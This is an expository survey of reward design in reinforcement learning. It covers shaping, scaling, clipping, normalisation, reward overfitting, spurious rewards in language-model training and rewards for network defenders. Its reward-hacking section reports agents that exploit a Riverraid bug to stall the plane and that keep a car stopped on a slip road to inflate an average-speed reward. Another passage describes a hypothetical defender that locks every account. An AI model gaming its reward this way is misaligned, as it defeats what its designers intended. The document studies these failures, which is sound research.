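Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe whatever the environment looks like. The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

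[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the episode ends at s₃ and the potential there is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on the starting state, not on what the agent does. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded.

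Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, set out the proof in terms of action values. With shaping, the value of action a in state s becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Because the equation holds for any policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

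The slides illustrate the danger of other bonuses with a bicycle that receives 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. If each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 and steps back earn no bonus, one step forward and one step back bring 2 − 1 = 1. The bicycle can repeat this loop for ever and collect more than 100. Potentials that rise by 3 with each state on the way to the goal also add 3 for a step forward, but they subtract 3 for a step back, so the loop loses 2, as it did without a bonus. The example is based on a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

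The same measure of progress, Φ, can serve as either kind of bonus. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two for a walking robot. Direct shaping adds Φ itself to the reward at each step, so an agent can keep collecting the bonus by staying wherever Φ is high. The potential-based version rewards improvements in Φ.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that the guarantee holds only if the potential is 0 in every state where an episode ends, including when time runs out. Otherwise, the last term in the sum does not vanish. An agent that finishes in a state with potential 5 keeps up to 5 points that an agent finishing elsewhere does not get, which may be enough to change the best policy.

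Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't guarantee that any other kind of added reward will leave the optimal policy as good at the original task. Many ordinary bonuses do no harm in a particular task, but the designer has to check that.

### Why neutral changes still affect training

These results describe the best policy, not how a network gets there with a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps.

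Rescaling a reward most directly changes the size of the updates. A value network compares its prediction with a target and changes its weights in proportion to the error, so larger rewards lead to larger changes. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that the effect is stronger in the lower layers, where the update depends on the error multiplied by the weights of the top layer. Both grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the update to these layers, and a learning rate that worked before may be far too high.

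The optimiser Adam removes much of this difference because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports such an effect in agents that play Atari games. But Adam also adds a small constant, epsilon, to the divisor, so very small rewards can still slow learning. Epsilon was 0.001 in that study. With that value, a steady gradient of 0.1 gives an update of 0.1/0.101 = 0.99 times the learning rate. If smaller rewards shrink the gradient to 0.0001, the update is 0.0001/0.0011 = 0.09 times the learning rate, about eleven times smaller.

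Adding a constant to the rewards causes a different problem because it makes all values large without increasing the differences between them. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop, where one of the three moves has a reward of 3.

| Discount factor | Value of state A | Value of state B | Value of state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
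| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |

The gap between the best and worst states is always about 2, and only such gaps matter for choosing actions. A 2% error in a value is harmless at γ = 0.8, but at γ = 0.99 it is as large as the gap. Adding 1 to every reward would raise the values in the last row by another 100.

To test this, they ran Q-learning on a queueing task that never ends, after adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards. The five versions have the same best policy, yet the agents learned at substantially different rates. The differences nearly disappeared with reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found the same on larger robot and Atari tasks. All five algorithms they tested, including PPO, SAC and DQN, did poorly when the rewards shared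 an offset, and centering made them insensitive to it. Centering does not carry over to tasks with episodes, because there subtracting the average can change the best policy.

Reward shifts and potential-based shaping also affect exploration. If an agent starts with a value of 0 for every action, adding 8 to all rewards makes the first action it tries look much better than the untried ones, so it tends to repeat that action. Subtracting 8 makes the untried actions look better, so it tries them all. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved more generally that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial values already include the potential.

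Poorly chosen initial values can cancel the benefit of a good shaping potential. Müller and Kudenko used the best possible potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. Under this potential, the best actions earn exactly 0 and all others earn less. When the agent's initial values were 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took longer to settle. When they were 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. An initial value of 1 makes every untried action look better than the right one, so the agent has to try them all. With −1, even a bad action looks good once the agent has tried it.

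Even a sensible potential can penalize progress early in training. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.05 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05. Cancellation along the trajectory eventually offsets this penalty, but the agent's first updates push it away from the better state.

Reward scale also affects exploration in algorithms that reward randomness, such as SAC. Suppose the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and choosing at random earns a bonus of 0.1. If someone divides the rewards by 100 but leaves the bonus alone, the right action is worth only 0.01 more, so the agent does better by choosing at random. Because the agent maximises the sum of reward and bonus, scaling only the reward can change the best policy, even in theory.

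### What clipping does

Clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. The original DQN clipped rewards so that one set of hyperparameters could work for many Atari games. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where all rewards are already between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but both are worth 1 after clipping, so the agent maximises the number of times it scores instead of its total points.

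Clipping and rescaling are therefore not interchangeable. Dividing the two rewards by 1,600 would give 0.016 and 1, which preserves their ratio. Clipping does not change a reward that has already been divided by 1,600, so the order of the two steps also matters.

### Experiments with reward scale

Henderson and colleagues tested reward scaling on DDPG because several earlier papers had multiplied rewards by 0.1 to get better results with it. They tried a range of multipliers on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five runs each. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn at scales below 0.01. The effect of a given scale also changed when they added layer normalisation, which standardises the size of the signals inside each layer. They took this as a sign that the problem comes from deep networks and gradient-based training, which fits the explanations above.

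Apart from the failures at very small scales, Henderson and colleagues found no consistent pattern across environments. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often did well. Islam and colleagues had earlier found that unscaled rewards gave much higher returns on HalfCheetah than the multiplier of 0.1 that two previous papers had reported as best. Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG is used as a baseline.

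In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO) on Catch, where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. The scores below have the multiplier removed and are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. Each is the average of the middle half of 12 runs. Pop-Art is a method that adjusts to the scale of the targets during training.

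| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

The task and its best policy are the same in all three rows, yet plain A2C drops from nearly perfect to random performance when the rewards are made either larger or smaller. Pop-Art fixes the problem for large rewards but not for small ones. The failure with small rewards may come from an exploration bonus that stays the same size while the rewards shrink.

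Multipliers of 0.001 and 1,000 are extreme, and smaller changes can do less harm. On a simplified version of Breakout, A2C kept 77% of its performance when rewards were a hundred times smaller and 92% when they were a hundred times larger. On a simplified Freeway, however, it lost over 99% when rewards were only ten times smaller. Researchers need to measure the effect of reward scale separately for each task.

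### Adaptive normalisation

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art so that DQN would not need clipping. The algorithm keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y, and the network learns the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives the prediction in the original units.

On its own, this would change every prediction whenever μ or σ changed. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the network's output for some state is 2, so the prediction is 2. A run of large rewards then moves μ to 10 and σ to 4. The same output would now give a prediction of 4 × 2 + 10 = 18. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes −2 and the prediction is still 4 × (−2) + 10 = 2.

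They tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved DQN. Without reward clipping, the typical size of the gradients differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. With clipping the factor was almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art it was under 100.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median gain of only 0.4%. The average gain was 34% because scores rose enormously on a few games, though they fell sharply on others. The agents' behaviour changed more than their scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it went for a valuable mothership, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the true rewards led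 the agent to a strategy that scored quickly but did worse over time. The comparison mixes two effects, since removing the clipping restored the real objective and Pop-Art made it learnable.

Pop-Art originally applied only to value-based methods. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended it to algorithms that also train a policy network, and normalised the policy's updates as well as the value estimates.

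### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent algorithms still use reward scaling, though its benefit depends on the task. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its agent, SimbaV2, with a version that lacks reward scaling. Across ten of the paper's control tasks, the version without scaling scored lower on six, by roughly 40 to 130 points on a scale of 1,000, and about the same on the other four. The uncertainty intervals overlapped on all six, so this is modest evidence for scaling.

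The effect of rescaling a reward also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents adjusted a setting of an evolutionary search program while it ran. Dividing the reward by the problem size helped a Double DQN agent a great deal but hardly helped PPO. But the best results with the scaled reward came from early in training, so scaling did not make the whole run stable.

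Normalisation can also do harm. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to gain influence over what happens next. Normalising the reward made no significant difference in tasks with continuous actions, but in the survival game Craftax-Classic, normalising throughout training significantly reduced the influence agents learned to gain. Varying the amount of normalisation on a schedule worked better.

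Normalisation can go wrong when it divides by a very small number. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, traces unstable training to this step. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if not. If half are correct, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If 99 are correct, the standard deviation is only about 0.1, and the single wrong answer gets about −10. If the checking program marked that answer wrong by mistake, the mistake has ten times the weight it would have when half the answers are correct. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give that answer −0.99.

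The choice of normalisation formula can matter as much as the choice to normalise. When *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a model to write reusable solvers, changing only the estimate of the largest possible reward used for normalisation cut the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. The change was probably not strictly neutral, because the reward had several parts and the new estimate may have altered their balance. The three runs with the new formula reached 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so the drop depended heavily on the seed.

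## When do two rewards for the same task teach different behaviour?

Potential-based shaping is proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Most rewards have no such proof, because a designer chooses numbers that seem to describe the task. Two reasonable-looking rewards may therefore have different best policies, so that even perfect training would produce different behaviour. They may also share a best policy that the agent finds with only one of them.

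Booth and colleagues studied both problems in Hungry Thirsty, where the aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. They define each reward function by four numbers, which are the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. For example, the sparse reward function is (0, 0, 1, 1).

### Rewards that suit only some settings

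Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes with each reward, and repeated this for several discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward by the number of steps without hunger over all of training, so rewards that taught the task quickly scored higher.

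They then retrained agents 1,000 times with the rewards whose results had changed most. The table shows some of these results, converted to average steps without hunger per episode.

| Reward | Result with one setting | Result with another |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) | 6 at γ = 0.99 | 47 at γ = 0.8 |
| (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5) | 50 at γ = 0.99 | 5 at γ = 0.5 |
| (−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) | 14 at learning rate 0.25 | 39 at learning rate 0.05 |

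A lower discount factor rescued one reward and ruined another, so neither value was simply better.

To see how common this was, they compared the full rankings of rewards using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two settings agree on which of a pair of rewards is better. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never do. Tau was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, which means agreement on about 53% of pairs, and 0.11 between the two learning rates. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since ten runs cannot reliably order two rewards of similar quality. But luck does not explain the differences in the table, which come from 1,000 runs each.

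Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained PPO, A2C, Q-learning and Double DQN (DDQN) with 107 rewards on a larger grid. The reward rankings were mostly unrelated across algorithms. The highest tau, 0.25, was between PPO and A2C, two related algorithms that both did best with the plain sparse reward. With the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), DDQN agents spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while A2C agents spent only 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap nearly halved, as often happens when researchers retest an extreme result, but it was still large.

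Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted if it beats another reward in the setting where the designer tested it but does worse than that reward across a wider range of algorithms, hyperparameters and environments.

### How experts write rewards

They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty. Each person had an hour, with a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

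Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by computing its best policy instead of training an agent. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore written a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

The usual cause was that participants ranked states by how good each seemed. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

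A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent eats for ten steps before it gets thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 walking to the food and 10 eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on the roughly one step in ten when it is thirsty, or about 0.17 per step. Most trips go worse than this example, since the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food about 61% of the time. Each number in the reward looks sensible on its own, but training adds them up, and only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

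The study also found overfitting in 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. This figure is less reliable. A participant counted as overfitting if any of their earlier rewards beat the final one by 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. That is only four steps per episode over 5,000 episodes, and with several rewards, three algorithms and ten runs each, some differences of that size could arise by chance. The test also did not account for how well the final reward did with the participant's own algorithm.

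Some differences were far too large to be chance, however. One participant tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which scored 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1), which is close to the earlier one, so much of the drop in score probably came from the scale.

### Judging the reward and the settings together

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had used trial and error to refine their latest reward. When training stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters. People therefore adjust the reward and the settings in turn, fitting each to the current version of the other.

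Ordinary comparisons are hard to interpret when a reward suits some algorithms or hyperparameters better than others. Suppose a team designs a reward while using its new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees the score fall. The component may be useful, or the reward may only suit the version that includes it. Comparing rewards with a single set of hyperparameters, as Bates and colleagues did in network defence, has the same problem, because one reward may do better only because those hyperparameters suit it.

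One remedy is to tune the reward and the hyperparameters together. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) did this for PPO and SAC by treating the weights of the shaping terms as additional hyperparameters. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the best reward weights and the best hyperparameters depended on each other in complicated ways. Tuning one and then the other can therefore miss the best combination. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that each team may tune to help training. Every team can then use the first as the task score.

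Booth and colleagues' results all come from one small grid, and the ranking of rewards may be more or less stable in larger tasks. Experts would probably make similar mistakes in larger tasks, though, because those tasks are harder to check by hand.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so this can happen without any intention to cheat. Seven of the 24 practitioners in the survey had seen an agent exploit a loophole in their latest reward.

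In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to play Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded the agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. This mostly worked, and agents with larger networks flew more skilfully and survived much longer. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they earned a high reward without flying.

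Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents do this more often. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, covering traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and Riverraid. Some rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, others replaced a goal with a different measure, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. They then trained networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them with a "true" reward that covered the whole aim.

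With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. Behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size in four of those five cases. In the clearest example, a car has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim included short journeys, but the flawed reward used the average speed of all cars instead. Small networks merged the car, slowing the traffic slightly, while larger ones kept it stopped on the slip road.

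An example with invented figures shows how stopping can raise a reward based on average speed. Suppose ten cars on the motorway drive at 30 metres per second if nobody merges and at 26 if one car does, while the merging car drives at 20. The average speed is (10 × 26 + 20)/11 = 25.5 if the car merges and (10 × 30 + 0)/11 = 27.3 if it stops. The stopped car never arrives, but its speed has little effect on an average over eleven cars.

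A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning. Checking the correlation between the flawed and the true reward would not have helped much either, because it was positive in most cases where hacking occurred. The correlation covers only situations that a policy already reaches, and a new strategy can lead to different ones. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored under 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

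The experiment is a limited guide to capability in general. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, and network size is only a stand-in for skill, although more training and finer control had similar effects in the cases tested. The "true" reward is also debatable in places. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the true reward measured the patient's costs.

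Some errors in a reward do more damage than others. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) rewarded agents using models that judge from images whether an agent has followed an instruction. Rewarding agents for things they had not done lowered their final scores more than failing to reward real successes. A likely reason is that a missed reward only slows learning, while a false one can teach the agent a different behaviour. Attackers of language models face the same problem when another model judges whether their attacks succeeded.

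*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an imperfect reward with a simple formula:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the true quality of an answer, s is an irrelevant feature that also earns reward, and α is the weight on quality. Suppose one answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0.1, and another has q = 0.6 and s = 1. With α = 0.8 the rewards are 0.74 and 0.68, so the better answer wins. With α = 0.7 they are 0.66 and 0.72, so the worse one does, even though quality still has most of the weight. The switch happens at α = 0.75, which fits the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues saw, though in their case the agents changed and the reward did not.

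Even a correct reward may not teach the intended method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained language models on a scheduling problem and a sequence problem whose solutions a program could check. Several reward designs improved scores, but often because the models relied more on superficial rules of thumb.

### Language models that improve with random rewards

In some language models, even a reward unrelated to the task can raise the task score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Like PPO, GRPO also clips large updates. Normally a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a method called reinforcement learning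 with verifiable rewards. Shao and colleagues replaced this reward with weaker and weaker ones.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
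| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with all five rewards, but more slowly with the coin toss. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin toss. Outside the Qwen family, the coin-toss and incorrect rewards almost never helped. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with them, and Llama3 models stayed flat or got worse.

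Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had already learned. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems with code and 28.0% without. Training with the coin-toss reward raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the model had used code on every problem and its accuracy with code had stayed the same, its score would have risen to 60.9%, an increase about half as large as the actual gain.

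Other tests partly support this explanation. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no code, the gain from that reward disappeared. But the wrong-answer reward still raised MATH-500 scores under the same restriction, so training must also have strengthened other behaviours. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition was one of these.

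### How can a coin toss train a model?

A reward decided by coin toss favours no answer on average, so its effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents this. Clipping typically limits a token (a word or part of a word) to 1.2 times its old probability. A token with probability 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so clipping never restricts its increase. Random updates would then favour whatever the model already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, though some runs still improved by chance.

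Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and found nearly the opposite. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They calculate that clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens, was too rare to provide a useful signal. Both teams report large differences between runs, so different random seeds may partly explain the conflict.

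Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula helps to explain why training was steadier for strong models. It does not explain why they improved, because losing less signal does not in itself improve a model, and the loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct.

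The same reward can also teach something with one algorithm and nothing with another, which is an extreme form of what Booth and colleagues found in their grid. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that with random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, as one would expect, but could rise or fall considerably under PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that the starting policy already preferred.

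### Did the models learn any mathematics?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were 0%. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not.

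This comparison changed more than the novelty of the problems, since it also tested a different skill, long arithmetic, and its accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers. But Shao and colleagues' own results point the same way. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random and incorrect rewards each added about 10 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

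Chen and colleagues object that contamination cannot be the whole explanation. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, raising its score from 65.6% to 76.6% in one run before training collapsed. Random rewards did not help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B much, although it may have seen the same test problems. However, Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's sources were also contaminated with MATH-500. Their results therefore show that having seen the test is not enough for a gain, but they leave open whether a model can gain on this test without having seen it.

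Another reply is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations did. Some of the training may only have taught the models to use the expected answer format. To adjust for this, Graphcore Research made a rough estimate by subtracting about 15 points from each gain, which leaves about 5 points for the coin-toss reward and about 15 for rewarding correct answers. The accurate reward then has a much clearer advantage.

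Later studies mostly agree that such training brings out what a model has already learned. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested more tasks and found that the odd effects depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. Llama did benefit from spurious rewards on two kinds of task. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the gains in Qwen models to particular layers that switch the model towards memorised answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards also changed the model's final choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

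In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or incorrect rewards as a control when testing a new training method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the correct-answer reward scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model, but only 7.7 points higher than the same model trained with random rewards.

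## Do simple rewards or detailed rewards train better network defenders?

Simulators for training network defenders usually come with a detailed reward that penalizes the defender for compromised computers and for taking certain actions. Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards would train better defenders. They clearly did in the more basic of the two simulators. In the more realistic one, which type of reward worked better depended on what the researchers measured.

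### The simulators and the rewards

In Yawning Titan, the more basic simulator, the computers form a line. The intruder enters at a fixed point and spreads from computers it already controls. Its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network or restore a computer. In an extended version, the defender can also place a decoy, which can stop an attack in advance.

MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2, a public competition in network defence. Its network has three subnets, and the intruder has to get from the user computers through the enterprise subnet to the operational server, its final target. The defender chooses among 145 actions.

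| Reward | Yawning Titan, at each step | MiniCAGE, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no computer is compromised | +1 if no computer is compromised and the intruder is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all computers are compromised | −1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised computer | Not tested |
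| Complex dense negative | The same, plus charges for actions, such as 0.5 for restoring a computer | The simulator's default reward |

They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting, then ran each agent's final policy for 1,000 episodes. The task score is the average number of compromised computers per step, including any that the defender restores before the step ends, so lower is better.

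"Sparse" is a slightly misleading name for the positive reward. It depends on a single condition, but a good defender meets that condition often and can earn +1 at every step.

### Results in Yawning Titan

The table shows the scores of PPO agents in the extended version, averaged over three orders of play. The overall average covers networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 computers.

| Reward | Overall average (95% interval) | 2 computers | 10 computers | 50 computers |
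|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 (1.38–2.63) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6.58 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 (2.02–3.36) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 9.75 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 (5.10–7.32) | 0.85 | 4.03 | 16.06 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 (5.14–7.44) | 0.98 | 3.21 | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 (9.10–11.47) | 1.19 | 7.47 | 26.76 |

The two rewards given for a clean network did far better than the two dense ones, but mostly in large networks. In a network of two computers, the complex dense reward beat the sparse positive-negative one. With DQN agents, the same two clean-network rewards had the best (lowest) overall averages, 1.12 and 1.48, against 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense rewards.

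The paper's breakdown by network size must contain a mistake, because it lists an average of 8.73 compromised computers for the complex dense reward in a network of five. The overall average of 6.21 does not seem to include this number, since a figure of about 1.65 is needed in its place to produce that average.

The best possible score depends on who moves first. If the intruder does, the best the defender can do is restore the computer straight away, which gives a score of 0.9 because the intruder attacks on 90% of its turns. In the network of 50 computers, the two best rewards, sparse positive and positive-negative, reached this score in all 25 of their runs. If the defender moves first, decoys can stop every attack, so the best score is 0. The sparse positive reward reached it in 23 runs and the positive-negative reward in 24. No run with any other reward was optimal in either case.

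In a third version, the order alternates from step to step, so the intruder sometimes acts twice in a row. Bates and colleagues consider this the most realistic version, since real attackers do not wait their turn. The average score in the large network rose to 27.0 with the sparse positive reward, 18.0 with the positive-negative reward and over 31 with the others. The best sparse positive run still scored 0.94, so that reward could produce a very good policy, but it had lost most of its advantage in reliability.

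The simple rewards also did not have the best average in every DQN setting. When the defender moved first, the dense negative reward had the best average, 0.77, compared with 1.25 for sparse positive-negative and 2.12 for sparse positive. The intervals were wide, so this does not establish that the dense reward is better there.

### Do the dense rewards have the wrong goal?

When the intruder moves first, the defender can earn the highest possible total under both rewards, 100 for sparse positive and 0 for dense negative, by restoring each computer before the step ends. Agents trained with the dense negative reward did not learn this policy in the large network. Bates and colleagues argue that detailed rewards can bias agents towards poor strategies, but that cannot explain this result, because the two rewards share a best policy.

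The complex dense reward has a somewhat different goal because it penalizes actions, which the task score does not. When the intruder moved first, agents with the sparse positive reward restored a computer at all 100 steps, which would be very disruptive in a real network. An operator who cares about disruption might therefore rank these agents differently. *SoK* describes a similar hypothetical defender that earns a high reward by locking every account.

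### Why the sparse negative reward fails

The sparse negative reward in Yawning Titan penalises only the loss of the whole network. Even without opposition, an intruder that attacks on 90% of its turns needs about 56 steps to take over 50 computers. A defender that restores computers at random may never lose them all, in which case every reward is 0 and the defender has no signal to learn from.

In a small network, an untrained defender receives the penalty more often, but this signal disappears as the defender improves. The penalty also reflects the task poorly, because losing 49 of 50 computers brings no penalty. In the extended version with the intruder moving first, agents trained with this penalty had an average return of 0.0, the best possible, while an average of 9.3 computers were compromised. An agent rewarded for a clean network instead earns its reward more often as it improves.

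### MiniCAGE: the ranking depends on the measure

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward had the best task score with both PPO and DQN, but the differences were small. The PPO agents' results were:

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Default dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised computers per step | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
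| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server per episode | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise computers per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to user computers per episode | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Default reward per step, mean | −1.37 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
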